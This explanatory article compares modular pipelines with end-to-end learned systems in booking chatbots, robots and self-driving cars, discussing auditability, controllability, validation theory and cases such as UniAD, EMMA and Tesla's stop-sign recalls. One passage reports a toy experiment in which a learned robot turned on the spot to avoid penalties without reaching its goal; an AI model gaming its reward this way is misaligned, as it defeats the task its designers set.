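# Safety of End-to-End Learned Systems and Modular Pipelines in Chatbots, Robots and Driving

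## What "modular" and "end-to-end" mean

Engineers build AI systems such as chatbots, robots and self-driving cars in two basic ways. A modular pipeline consists of separate components that each do their own task and pass defined outputs to one another. In a car, one component detects pedestrians, another predicts where they will walk, and a third plans a path that avoids them. A single-network system uses one neural network to map the input to the final output, with no component boundaries at run time. "End-to-end" usually refers to single-network systems, but many engineers also use it for systems with many components, so a claim that "end-to-end" systems are safe or unsafe is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which kind they mean.

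The difference matters for safety because a person can inspect, test or intervene at the interfaces between components. An interface is the point where one component passes its output to the next, and the format of that output. If a person can read and check the output there, as with a list of detected objects, it is an explicit intermediate output. Fusing the components removes some or all of these outputs. The effect on safety depends on what people could actually do with the interfaces and on what the fused system does better.

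### A booking and a pedestrian, in a pipeline

Suppose somebody types "A cheap Chinese place in the north of town, please" to a booking chatbot. In a classical system, a language-understanding component turns the sentence into labelled fields, or slots: food = Chinese, price range = cheap, area = north. The dialogue manager then keeps track of the conversation and picks the next step. One part of it, the state tracker, merges the new values with whatever the customer typed earlier and holds a probability for each possible value of each slot, since people are vague and change their minds. The system queries a database with the most probable values. According to *Generative Dialog Policy for Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (2019), the system should ask the user for more constraints if several entries match. If one matches, the system offers it. A text generator words the offer, and once the customer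 agrees, the dialogue manager sends off the booking with the name, time and party size.

In *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016), Wen, Vandyke and colleagues built a neural version of this chain, up to the offer, for 99 restaurants in Cambridge, England. In the last step, the generator writes a sentence with placeholders for the facts, and the system fills them in from the database entry. This makes the chatbot very unlikely to invent a restaurant, although it can still garble a sentence.

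*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence of work in a self-driving car: sensing and localization, then perception, prediction, planning and control. The following example uses invented but realistic numbers for a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

- Perception puts out a line such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, 2 metres right of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second".
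- Prediction forecasts that the pedestrian will be in the path in about 1.4 seconds. The car would arrive after 2 seconds.
- Planning picks a trajectory that stops 3 metres short, which takes a steady deceleration of about 2.9 metres per second squared.
- Control turns that trajectory into brake commands.

Anyone with the log can redo this arithmetic, and can tell a missed pedestrian from a bad forecast.

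*Pylot* (2021) presents a research platform for driving software with such interfaces. Its components exchange timestamped messages, such as the bounding boxes that mark detected objects. A developer can swap one object detector for another because the next component depends on the format of the message and not on how the detector works. In the common publisher-subscriber style of software, downstream components can also depend on the detector's speed, so switching to a slower or faster detector forces developers to retune how often those components run. Pylot's design avoids this.

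In symbols, a pipeline of three components is

y = h(g(f(x)))

where x is the camera input, f is perception, g is prediction, h is planning and control together, and y is the command to the car. The values in between, z₁ = f(x) and z₂ = g(z₁), are readable. Where the components are learned, each has its own training loss, meaning a number that measures its error and that training pushes down. One loss compares z₁ with boxes that people drew by hand, another compares z₂ with the paths that pedestrians really took, and a third scores the plan. A single network is simply

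y = F(x)

with one loss on y. The steering network that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built at NVIDIA is about as pure a case as exists. Its loss was the mean squared difference between the network's steering command and the human driver's, and nobody gave it labels for lanes or road edges.

### The same two tasks in one network

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, write this for a model that also takes images: if T is the text input, V the images and O = (o₁, …, oₙ) the output, then O = G(T, V), and

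P(O | T, V) = ∏ P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, T, V)

so each output token depends on everything in the input and on every token already written.

A chatbot of this kind takes the whole conversation as T and writes its reply token by token. It has no state tracker, so there is no separate value such as "area = north" that a developer could print out. The network's internal numbers carry that information in some form, mixed with everything else. To book a table, the chatbot still has to reach the restaurant's computer. The neural chatbots of 2015 could not do this, as Wen and colleagues pointed out, because they only turned one sequence of words into another. Later systems write a structured request to an outside program as part of their output, as the system in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2017) already did. A single-network chatbot that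 books tables therefore has a readable interface only where the request leaves the network. If the chatbot changed "north" to "south", the log would show the request for a table in the south but not how the change happened.

For the pedestrian, EMMA itself is the example. It is a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo, built on Google's Gemini. Its inputs are the camera video, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and its output is a list of future positions written as plain text:

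O_trajectory = G(T_intent, T_ego, V)

Training this network requires only a record of where the car went next, so no one has to label the pedestrian. A further step converts the positions into steering and acceleration, so even this network does not control the car directly.

EMMA can also write out a rationale. It describes the scene, lists critical objects with coordinates ("pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]"), describes what each is doing (the example has someone on the pavement "maybe preparing to cross the street"), and names one of 12 high-level decisions, such as keeping the current low speed. The rationale follows the pipeline's order of perception, prediction and planning, but EMMA's trajectory can draw on the camera images directly, whatever the text contains, while a planner in a strict pipeline receives only z₂. Hwang and colleagues found that putting the rationale before or after the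 trajectory made no significant difference to quality. They suggest producing the trajectory first and stopping there when time is short, although the rationale cannot have influenced the plan in that order.

EMMA belongs to a wider family called vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output movements for a robot or car. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a robot model that expressed actions as text tokens. Developers usually start with a language model that already handles images and train it further to output actions.

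### Three questions inside one phrase

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" names a training strategy, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said. Published definitions differ. Singh (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning*, defines end-to-end driving as a fully differentiable system, which is close to Anguelov's sense. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) defines it as a self-contained system that maps sensor input directly to driving actions. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) requires only that a neural network make the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages its training took. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, rightly call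 the term overloaded, because it combines at least three questions: whether developers train the parts jointly, whether component boundaries exist at run time, and whether a person can read what passes between the parts.

**Joint training.** End-to-end training means training all parts of a system together on the error of the final output. A pipeline can have this too. The chain rule gives the effect of the perception parameters θ on the final loss L:

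∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂z₂) · (∂z₂/∂z₁) · (∂z₁/∂θ)

Training can then adjust perception according to how the car drove, provided that every factor in the product exists and is informative. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) identifies planning as the obstacle in older driving software, because perception and prediction were already differentiable but the planner was not. The database query is a similar obstacle in the Cambridge restaurant system, because it picks the single most probable value of each slot, an all-or-nothing step with no useful slope.

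That system also illustrates how loosely people use the phrase "end-to-end". Wen and colleagues call it "end-to-end trainable" in their paper's title, by which they mean that every module except the database operator can learn from data. They first trained the state trackers on separate labels, then froze them and trained the rest on the wording of the replies. By the definition above, that is not end-to-end training of the whole system.

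Systems trained end-to-end differ in whether they have clear boundaries between their parts at run time. The 2016 steering network has convolutional layers intended to extract features and later layers intended to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues note that they could not make a clean break between the two functions because they trained the network end-to-end. UniAD, the driving system in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has named modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy (which areas of the road other things will fill) and planning. These modules remain separate even though Hu and colleagues train tracking and mapping together for six passes through the data and then everything together for 20.

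**Readable values.** A boundary between modules is of limited use to an inspector if nobody can read what crosses it. In early self-driving software, according to Understanding AI, a programmer decided how to represent each object, so the record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. In newer designs the record is a vector, a row of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. UniAD's modules pass such vectors, called queries. People can still get boxes and maps from the modules, but those are largely a byproduct. Hu and colleagues report a case where the planned path remained reasonable although tracking had failed to detect objects. They count this as a strength, and it probably is for driving, but it makes the log harder to interpret because the car responded sensibly to something the log does not list.

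In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), the mapping, motion and occupancy modules run alongside the planner and send it no output, so an operator can switch them off while the car drives without changing the plan. They matter during training, when all the modules shape a shared internal representation of the scene. When Weng and colleagues removed occupancy prediction from training, the average collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64% in an open-loop test, in which the system's actions do not change what it encounters next. Training a system to produce a readable output can thus improve its planner, even if the planner does not use that output to make decisions.

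The table sets four designs against the three questions.

| Design | Parts trained jointly? | Component boundaries at run time? | Readable values between parts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical pipeline | No, each part has its own loss or hand-written rules | Yes | Yes: slots, boxes, forecast paths | The booking chatbot and driving pipeline above |
| Jointly trained modules | Yes | Yes | Mostly no: learned vectors, with readable values available on the side | UniAD |
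| Single network with extra readable outputs | Yes | No | No handover to read; text or boxes come out with the action | EMMA with its rationale |
| Single network with a runtime checker | Yes for the network; the checker is separate | One, between network and checker | Yes at that one point, no inside the network | A trajectory planner followed by a collision check |

A runtime checker is a separate component that can block or replace the learned core's output while the system runs. Real systems can fit more than one row of the table. UniAD, for example, has something close to a runtime checker. After the planner proposes a path, an optimization step used only at run time pushes the path away from areas the system expects to be occupied. But the same network produces both the occupancy forecast and the plan, so this step is not an independent check.

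A hybrid combines a large learned core with explicit components or checks. The simplest example is a network with a checker. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the term more broadly for end-to-end systems that keep some modular elements. Waymo's commercial system, which has three jointly trained modules, would count as a hybrid in that broader sense.

Robot controllers divide along similar lines. Kadam and Parsa distinguish monolithic models such as RT-2 from dual systems, in which a slow vision-language model passes learned features to a fast action module trained jointly with it, and from hierarchical models. In a hierarchical model the upper level emits something a person can read, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn in two dimensions, and a separately trained lower level carries it out. With A for the actions, I for the images, q for the robot's own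 joint state, ℓ for the instruction and z for the readable step, and leaving out the time indices, they factor the controller as

π(A | I, ℓ, q) = π_low(A | I, q, z) · π_high(z | I, ℓ)

The lower level receives both z and the images I, so a person who reads "pick up the cup" sees only part of what drove the arm. The formula alone does not specify how much z influences the arm's motion.

### A short history

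End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN showed that a neural network could steer a car on public roads. A 2004 project, DAVE, trained a small radio-controlled car to cross rough ground, and it averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments. Bojarski and colleagues returned to the idea at NVIDIA in 2016 with far more computing power and about 72 hours of recorded driving. Their car steered itself roughly 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. Chatbots changed in a similar way. Sequence-to-sequence networks produced free conversation in 2015, and between 2016 and 2017 several groups joined neural networks to state tracking and databases so that the systems could complete tasks. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez,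 replaced the whole stack from camera input to vehicle actuation, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single neural network. Today's general chatbots have a large language model at their core, and such models have started to move into robotics. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues handed 14 of the 100 tasks in a simulated household-robot contest to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model is a single network, and calls to observation and motion tools were its interface to the robot.

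### Controllability, auditability and failure localization

Controllability is the ability to change, forbid or require one behaviour without affecting the others. Auditability is the ability to determine from records what the system did and why. Failure localization means finding which part of a system caused a failure.

Driving researchers sometimes use "controllability" more narrowly. Guan and colleagues call it a key limitation of networks that purely imitate drivers, because the same view of a junction may require a left turn or a right turn. They describe how later systems took a route command as an extra input. A car that obeys "turn left" is controllable in that sense, though its owner may still be unable to forbid a particular manoeuvre.

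A system can easily have one of the three properties without the others, though people tend to speak of them as if they all came with modularity. For example, if an operator filters the output of a single-network chatbot to reject any booking for more than eight people, the operator has complete control over that behaviour. But if the network keeps proposing tables for twelve, the records show each blocked request but not why the network made it.

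The reverse happens in a pipeline with learned parts. Suppose the log shows that the state tracker gave "south" a probability of 0.6, that the query used "south", and that the booking followed from the query. The owner can see what happened (auditability) and which component failed (failure localization), but has little control over that one behaviour, because the tracker is itself a trained network and retraining it on sentences like the one it got wrong may change how it handles others.

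A good record does not always identify a faulty component. In the pedestrian example, suppose that perception places the person slightly too far from the road, prediction has them enter it slightly late, and the planner leaves a margin that would have covered either error but not both. The log is complete and each value in it caused the next, but no single component failed, because each stayed within its tolerance. An engineer can also sometimes find the faulty component when the records are poor. If only the camera footage was saved, the engineer can replay the scene with a different detector, and if the collision disappears, the original detector is the most likely cause. This test isn't possible in a single network, which has no separate detector to replace, though there may be other ways to find the fault.

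## Why designers fuse the components

Designers who fuse components knowingly give up tests like swapping the detector and replaying a crash. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, told a conference that the company used to build explicit modules because doing so was "so much easier to debug", as Understanding AI reports. He gave his reasons for the change in a post on X on 25 October 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces his list, which includes human values that are hard to codify, ill-defined interfaces, training signals that flow through the whole system, rare situations, response time and the benefits of scale. Together with an older worry about compounding errors, this gives five main arguments. They need separate treatment because some support only joint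 training, while others support removing the boundaries between components altogether.

### Lost information

A planner in a strict pipeline has only the information that the interface carries. Suppose perception f turns two scenes, x and x′, into the same record, so that f(x) = f(x′), although the scenes call for different actions. Any planner h will do the same thing in both, because h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)), and will be wrong in at least one. The record in the earlier pedestrian example held a position, a direction and a speed, so a pedestrian watching the car and one looking at a phone would produce the same record.

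Adding fields helps only up to a point. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that driving is not a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough to drive well. Waymo therefore lets training determine what its system records about each object. For a pedestrian, that might include the positions of the head, arms and legs.

This is a good argument against fixed, hand-chosen formats, but Waymo's solution keeps the boundary and changes what the components pass across it, with some loss of readability. Jointly trained systems can have bottlenecks too. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies one in UniAD, the jointly trained driving system described earlier, whose planning part compresses the whole scene into a single learned vector. When the researchers trained that part to score speeds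 on several criteria, UniAD's driving score fell from 45.12 to 40.50 in a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it meets next. When they kept the same training objective but used a new planning part with a separate vector for each criterion, the score rose to 59.44.

### Compounding errors

If a system has five stages, each right 98% of the time, and needs all five to be right, it succeeds with probability

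0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90% of the time. This assumes that the stages fail independently and that no later stage recovers from an earlier error.

Independence is close to the worst case. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one stage fails is at most 5 × 2% = 10%, so the system is right at least 90% of the time. If all five stages fail on exactly the same inputs, for example in heavy fog, it is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent but later stages correct half of each stage's errors, the result is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Real pipelines do correct some errors. A tracker can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one video frame, and a planner's safety margin absorbs small errors in position.

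The calculation also gives no error rate for the fused alternative, whose errors can also compound. Guan and colleagues explain that a network that imitates human drivers may drift slightly from what a human would do and reach situations that are rare in its training data. It makes larger errors there, and these can build up until the car leaves its route or collides with something.

Direct comparisons favour fusing the components. In *HiP-AD* (2025), a version that ran perception and planning side by side, exchanging information as they went, significantly outperformed one that ran perception before planning. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that joining perception and planning raised PDMS, a composite score for planned trajectories, by 2.8 points. It attributes the gain to less lost information and less accumulated error, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Both papers also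 compared their own design with a sequential variant that the researchers had less reason to tune.

### Training towards the final result

Training on the final result can train a perception component to avoid the errors that matter most. Two detectors may each miss one object in a hundred, but one that misses pedestrians at the kerb is far more dangerous than one that misses parked cars across the road. Guan and colleagues point out that detection scores may have little to do with planning. Hu and colleagues accept a lower tracking score for UniAD than a specialised tracker achieves (0.359 against 0.378), arguing that perception in their system exists to serve the plan.

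A pipeline can also be trained jointly, so this premise does not require removing the boundaries between components. It also depends on a good final loss. In driving, that loss is usually the distance between the planned path and the path a human took, which is only a stand-in for safety. In UniAD's own tests, a run-time step that pushes the path away from occupied areas cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but increased the distance from the human path from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. A loss that measured only imitation would have penalized this change even though it reduced collisions.

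### Judgments that are hard to write down

Elluswamy wrote in his post that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult." His example, according to wallstreetcn, is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to weigh the depth of the water against the view ahead and the chance of an oncoming car, and then do the same for thousands of other trade-offs. Human drivers make such choices all the time, so recordings of their driving show how to make them.

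This is a strong reason to learn the planner from data but a weaker reason to fuse it with perception, because a learned planner can still take a readable list of objects as its input. Recordings also include people's bad habits. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Someone has to choose and weight those rewards, so part of the codifying remains in another form.

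### Scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first, but their methods later lost to search or learning on a larger scale.

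Tesla and Wayve, a London driving startup, apply this lesson to cars. Wayve's CEO, Alex Kendall, contrasts its single network with the older practice of splitting the problem into components and largely hand-engineering them. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* credits Wayve's approach with adapting to new vehicles and cities in weeks, though this is an investor's account. Tesla adopted the idea later. Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk was unconvinced by Wayve's approach when he first heard of it, and that Tesla at first chose separate modules.

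Sutton's lesson is about built-in human knowledge, not the number of components. One of his examples, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search with little learning and was not a single trained network. Three large modules that learn from all the available data fit the lesson about as well as one. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which matters to a company that has to decide whether its cars are safe this year. His evidence is also about typical performance in tasks such as games and speech recognition, where a rare error does far less harm than a driving error that kills someone.

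### Why splitting a task can make learning cheaper

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) makes the best-known theoretical case against fusing components. Both researchers worked at Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance systems. The paper argues that validating a system as a whole takes on the order of 1/ε examples, where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. If the true rate is 2ε, a tester will see one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples on average, so with far fewer examples the tester cannot distinguish the bad system from an acceptable one. Training the system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples than validating it.

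They then split the problem into meaningful parts. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if the camera misses it, the radar misses it and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. They call an event z₁ "c-approximately independent" of z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c · P(z₁)

that is, if the second event makes the first at most c times as likely. When each of T events meets this condition given the ones before it,

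P(all T occur) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

With three events of probability one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers only need to bound each event separately. By the paper's formula, about 23 million examples with no occurrence of any of the events would bound all three at one in a million with 99% confidence. Testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take about 10¹⁸ examples. In general, the gap is exponential because testing the events separately takes roughly ε^(−1/T) examples, while the direct test takes 1/ε.

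The chances of failure multiply here because every safeguard has to fail before there is an accident, whereas the compounding-error argument multiplies chances of success because every stage has to work. The result depends heavily on c being small. If fog makes the camera miss half the vehicles that the radar misses, c is 500,000 and the second sensor adds almost nothing. Testers cannot easily check c for two rare failures, because they would need many cases in which one sensor had already failed.

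Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the whole system almost never fails when every submodule works. They bound the system's failure rate by twice the sum of the submodules' failure rates, plus the probability of such a failure. Their example is a tyre explosion. But such failures also include those caused by hazards for which nobody built a submodule, and there is less reason to think these are negligible.

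Training can also fail for lack of a usable signal. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a system k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The system had to determine whether the number of downward lines was even or odd. One network looked at each image and a second combined the results. When they trained both networks on the final answer alone, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also trained the first network on which way each line sloped, the system reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every k they tried.

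They analysed an idealised version of the task and found that the useful part of the gradient, which training uses to adjust the network, shrinks exponentially with k. Even-or-odd questions are an extreme case, because one wrong slope reverses the answer and training does not reward partial progress in the first network. Driving is usually less sensitive to a single error. Both versions used the same two networks, so the experiment supports labelling intermediate steps during training but does not show that a system needs separate components at run time.

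*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) reports similar trouble with even simpler parts. Glasmachers built a module with 94 adjustable weights that only had to copy a number from 1 to 10 through a narrow layer. When he stacked these modules, each extra one multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs failed within the limit of a billion gradient computations. In a toy planning game with 24 states, he trained a model of the world together with a component that chose moves. This worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each part learned easily when trained alone. Glasmachers concedes that his examples are "somewhat contrived".

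Newer theory covers models that apply one rule repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes one token after another. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training shows every step of a T-step solution, the number of examples needed does not depend on T, provided the rule comes from a class with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a class can fit). With final answers only, the number grows at most in proportion to T, which is much slower than exponential growth, and for some classes it does grow that fast. Learning from final answers can still take too much computing time. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, it is computationally hard even for some simple models that learn efficiently from the steps.

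Learning a task end to end can also take fewer examples than learning it step by step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a class of rules for which learning a single step takes many examples, but the result after two steps is the same whichever rule is correct, so learning that result takes no examples. A designer who insists on accurate intermediate outputs may likewise need extra training examples to learn detail that the final action never uses.

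### What pretraining and scale changed

Glasmachers's 2017 experiments mostly started from random weights, but developers of large systems rarely start that way now. He found that a module could learn once the others were trained, which is close to current practice. Waymo's EMMA, for example, started from the pretrained model Gemini. Hu and colleagues trained UniAD's perception first because this made the later joint training faster and more stable. Language models that learn from written-out solutions get the benefit of intermediate labels within a single network.

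More data also helped, and Nebot and Berrio Perez credit scale for the return of end-to-end driving. Earlier networks could handle only fairly simple roads, while networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming. Large fused systems therefore work despite the failures in the 2017 experiments, partly because of the labels and staged training that worked better in those experiments.

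Pretraining does not reduce the number of miles needed to validate a driving system. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a certain kind of crash, and each mile counts as an independent trial, its operator can say with 99% confidence that this crash happens less than once in about 43 million miles. Strictly, that holds only if the software stayed the same throughout.

### UniAD's attempt to have both

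In UniAD, the best paper at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference, Hu and colleagues tried to combine joint training with stages that people could still inspect. They trained several versions and compared the plans each one produced on recorded drives.

| Version | Average collision rate | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with separate output heads on shared features | 0.941% | 1.154 m |
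| Planner with no intermediate tasks | 0.773% | 1.131 m |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion forecasting | 0.717% | 1.014 m |
| All of these plus occupancy prediction | 0.430% | 1.004 m |

Training the intermediate tasks side by side with separate heads gave a higher collision rate than having no intermediate tasks. The tasks helped when they fed the planner, and most of the drop in collisions came with occupancy prediction. Some of that drop may be due to the run-time step that uses the occupancy forecast to adjust the path, rather than to better learning.

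Later systems achieved better results with less of this structure. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) drops the UniAD modules that need expensive labels and reports a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. Weng and colleagues ran the modules in parallel instead of in sequence and report up to 43.3% fewer collisions than earlier work.

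All of these comparisons are open-loop, however, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD had not been demonstrated in a closed-loop test. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found that a planner given only the car's own state, such as its speed, and no information about other road users matched leading methods on the same measures. A lower collision rate on these tests is therefore weak evidence of safer driving.

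### Hazards that an interface cannot express

Lost information matters most for safety when it concerns a hazard. Suppose an interface has categories for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a mattress falls off a truck. Perception may misclassify the mattress or omit it, and even a good planner cannot avoid an object missing from its input. The best-known example of an interface failure is Uber's fatal crash in 2018, in which the software kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. Sadat, Casas and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies added a separately trained fail-safe to catch perception mistakes, but that it was hard to decide which system to trust.

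A fused network has no fixed list of categories, so it can in principle react to the mattress, depending on what it has learned. Hu and colleagues found that UniAD failed mainly in unusual situations, such as scenes with large trucks and trailers, even though learned vectors connect its modules. An engineer can also see that "mattress" is missing from a list of categories, but would find it much harder to spot the same gap in a network's weights.

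Waymo has partly fused its components. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the industry's early collection of specialised modules, with one for pedestrians, another for cars and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. The company now prefers fewer, larger models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It has not merged everything into one model, and Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. With three modules and a separate runtime checker, Waymo's engineers can still test whether the sensor module finds every object in a scene whose contents they know.

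## Changing or enforcing one behaviour

When a test reveals a missed object or an unwanted behaviour, the engineers have to change the system. Controllability combines three abilities, and a system may have some without the others. Here π(s) is what a system does in situation s, π′(s) is what it does after a change, and S is the set of situations in which the owner wants different behaviour.

- Editing means that π′(s) is what the owner wanted in most of S.
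- Guaranteeing a limit means that π′(s) never falls in a forbidden set B, for any s in S.
- Knowing that nothing else changed means having good grounds to believe that π′(s) = π(s) everywhere outside S.

A change that works in 99 cases out of 100 is a successful edit but not a guarantee. An update can also enforce a refund limit perfectly but make the chatbot worse at booking tables.

### Stop signs in code and in training data

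Tesla has dealt with the same behaviour, rolling slowly through a stop sign, both in hand-written code and in a trained network. In October 2020 it gave some drivers a "rolling stop" function, which let the car cross an all-way-stop junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. Tesla later listed the conditions for this in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. In symbols, with one term for each of the seven conditions,

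roll = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c₇

and if any condition failed, the car was to stop completely.

To remove the behaviour, Tesla only had to make that expression always false. It met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on 20 January to disable the function, and planned to start sending the update to the 53,822 affected cars in early February. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused.

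This edit also probably changed little else, because the function acted only when all seven conditions held. In every other situation, the car makes the same decision with the function switched off. Later events can still differ, for instance if a driver behind does not expect the full stop.

The edit did not guarantee that the cars would stop. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for four reasons, one of which again concerned stop signs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla described the problem as the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position". NHTSA (2023) wrote in a letter that the car might enter the junction without coming to a complete stop. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis, and its filing gives no cause. Disabling one function removes one cause of a behaviour, but the rest of the software may still produce it, for example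 by misjudging where the stop line is.

Tesla then replaced the hand-written code with a network that imitated human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive with version 12 of the software that Musk live-streamed in August 2023. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had basically none of them, including any line telling the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed down, drove over the stop line and continued. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted, though Kothari does not specify whether the car in the demonstration had already received that training. The drive is more than three years old, so it is evidence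 about the method and not about Tesla's current software. Fortune reports that Tesla switched highway driving to an end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024.

A network like this has no rolling-stop function to switch off, so its developers have to change its training data. Tesla was already selecting its data. *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's account of human reviewers who graded video clips and looked for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". If Elluswamy's figure is right, even drivers of that standard roll through stop signs, so selecting clips this way may not remove the behaviour.

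Suppose, as a simplification, that the network copies drivers' choices in the proportions in which it sees them. Full stops make up 0.5% of the clips. If trainers count each full stop w times as heavily as a rolling one, the network stops fully in a share

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

of cases. Half the time requires w = 199, and 99% of the time requires w of about 19,700. The share never reaches 100% unless the trainers remove every rolling stop, and even then the network may do something else at a junction unlike any in its data.

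Heavy weighting can also teach the network the wrong rule. The few drivers who stop fully probably often do so because another car is crossing, so the network might learn to stop for traffic rather than for the sign. Trainers can avoid this by staging or simulating full stops at empty junctions, or by rewarding full stops directly. They still have to test whether the car has become more hesitant at roundabouts or green lights, because the same network weights control its behaviour there. A separate checker that overrides the network at stop signs would avoid retraining, but it would need a reliable way to detect the signs.

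### Learned components are entangled too

The stop-sign case compares code with training, which is only partly a comparison between modular and fused systems, because most components of a modern pipeline are also trained. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on experience at Google to argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that boundaries between trained components protect much less than boundaries between pieces of ordinary code. They summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input to a trained model shifts, the model may come to use all its other inputs differently, whether developers retrain it or it adapts as it runs.

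Even correcting an error can cause harm. Sculley and colleagues describe a model whose input is badly calibrated. The model has probably learned to compensate, so an update that corrects the input makes the model's output wrong. Suppose a car's perception component reports every distance 10% too short. Its planner has learned from human driving to start braking when a pedestrian is 30 metres away, which the perception component reports as 27 metres. After engineers correct the distances, the planner doesn't start braking until the pedestrian really is 27 metres away. If the car then brakes as hard as before, a stop that used to leave 3 metres to spare leaves none.

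A better component can also make the whole system worse when two components back each other up. Take a car that fails to see a pedestrian only if both its camera and its radar software miss them, with invented numbers:

| | Camera misses | Radar misses | Radar also misses, when the camera misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| After the update | 2% | 5% | 50% | 1% |

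The new camera software makes half as many errors, but the remaining errors are mostly in heavy rain, when the radar also has trouble. So the car now misses five times as many pedestrians.

Developers sometimes create further dependencies by training a small model to correct the output of an existing one. Stacking several such corrections can lead to what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

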